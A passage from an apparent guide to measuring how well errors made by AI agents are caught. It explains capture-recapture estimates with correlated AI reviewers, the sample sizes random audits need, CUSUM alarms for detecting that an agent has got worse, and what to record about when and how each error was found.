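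Briand and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on eight versions of software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known errors. Six to eight professionals at NASA had inspected each version separately. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared each team's estimates with the true number. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the six methods was accurate enough to use. With three inspectors, the method they recommended was typically 27% too low, and some of the others occasionally gave estimates that were far too high. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that such methods underestimate the remaining errors, though a correction based on past inspections helped.

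The recommended method, known as the jackknife, allows for errors that differ in difficulty. In its simplest form,

N = D + f × (k − 1) ÷ k

where *D* is the number of different errors found, *f* is the number that only one checker found, and *k* is the number of checkers. If four people find 30 errors and 12 of these are on only one list, the estimate is 30 + 12 × 3/4 = 39.

Four AI reviewers are cheap to run, but they may not count as four independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. Reviewers like these will find many of the same errors, so the formula will give a low estimate of how many are left.

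### Random audits

In a random audit, someone picks finished tasks by chance and checks them much more thoroughly than usual, for instance by redoing the work. If a share *p* of tasks is wrong, each one is right with probability 1 − p, and all *n* tasks in the sample are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of tasks contain an error, an audit of 100 tasks has a 63% chance of including at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% requires auditing 299 tasks, or about 3,000 if the error rate is 0.1%. An audit of 100 tasks that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence of good work, since even an error rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in 20.

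Common errors are much easier to catch this way. In the concert app, 204 of 684 scheduled shows had no coordinates, so anyone who checked ten random shows would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one without them.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who catches only 39% of errors, as the programmers in the coding experiment did, would need to check 767 tasks instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The sample must also be random. A team may have good reason to check the tasks an agent flags as doubtful, but it should count those separately because they are more likely to be wrong.

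Auditing work that reviewers have approved measures how many errors they miss. If the office audits 100 approved tasks and finds two errors, it can estimate that about ten of the roughly 500 tasks it approves each week are wrong. The true number could plausibly be from one to 35, so the office would need to combine several weeks of audits to get a useful figure.

### Noticing that an agent has got worse

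Suppose the office audits 50 random tasks a week. At its usual error rate of 2%, it finds one error a week on average. After a software update, the rate doubles to 4%. The office could raise an alarm whenever it finds five errors in one week, but then it would ignore evidence that builds up over several slightly bad weeks.

A CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total instead:

new total = old total + errors this week − 1.5

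Each week, the office adds the number of errors found in its audit to a running total and subtracts 1.5, which is halfway between the one error a week it expects and the two it would see if the rate doubled. If the result is negative, the total returns to zero. If the next six audits find 2, 3, 1, 4, 2 and 3 errors, a total that starts at zero goes to 0.5, 2, 1.5, 4, 4.5 and 6. An alarm set at five goes off in the sixth week, even though no single week had five errors.

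| Alarm rule | Average wait for a false alarm at 2% | Average time to notice a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Five errors in one week | 312 weeks | 20.4 weeks |
| Running total of 5 | 298 weeks | 9.5 weeks |
| Four errors in one week | 56 weeks | 7.2 weeks |
| Running total of 3 | 56 weeks | 5.7 weeks |

With a limit of 5, the running total gives a false alarm about once every six years and takes less than half as long to detect the change. Lowering the limit to 3 shortens the delay by almost another four weeks but raises the false alarm rate to about one a year. A separate count can be faster at detecting a sudden large change. For a shift of three standard deviations, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average delays of 2.0 observations for single measurements and 2.6 for a CUSUM, and notes that people often use both.

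The CUSUM total never falls below zero because a long run of good work could otherwise hide a later decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared two charts for monitoring surgeons. Each run of their simulation had 93 operations with the expected death rate, followed by six deaths in a row. Right after the sixth death, the CUSUM was above its alarm limit in every run, while a chart that let surgeons build up credit was above its limit in 32% of runs.

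Steiner and Woodall's version also updates after every case. With an expected error rate of 2% and an alarm designed to catch a doubling of the odds, each error adds 0.67 to the total and each correct result subtracts 0.02. But any formula needs many cases to detect a change in how often a rare event occurs. When the death rate doubled from 1% to 2%, only 32% of their CUSUM charts were above the limit at the 200th patient.

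Each team has to choose its own alarm limit, because the right one depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested three limits for medical prediction models, recommends no default for this reason. An alarm also doesn't prove that the agent got worse, since the tasks may have become harder or a new auditor may be stricter. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of hospital births, advises checking the data first.

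### What to record

To measure detection latency, a team needs several times for each error, along with the name or role of whoever noticed it. The office might record a wrong price like this:

| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made the error | 2 March, 10:00 | Agent's action log |
| The first sign appeared | 4 March, 09:00 | Customer's email |
| A billing clerk noticed it | 6 March, 14:00 | Clerk's report |
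| The clerk found the cause | 6 March, 16:00 | Clerk's report |

The sign appeared after 47 hours, someone noticed it 53 hours later, and the diagnosis took another two hours. The office would gain more from reading its email sooner than from better diagnostic tools. It could not have learned this from the date of the clerk's report alone.

The first two times usually have to come from logs and old messages after someone finds the error, so the office must keep those logs and messages for longer than errors typically stay hidden. Even a complete record leaves out errors nobody has found yet, which is another reason to plant known errors.

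The record should also show how each error was found, such as by a test, a reviewer, an audit or a customer. If customers report a growing share of the errors, internal checks are probably catching less, even if the total is falling. For capture-recapture, the team also has to note every checker who found the error, not just the first. The team should record checks that found nothing too, including how many tasks someone examined and how closely. Otherwise, readers of the record can't tell whether a week with no recorded errors was checked at all.
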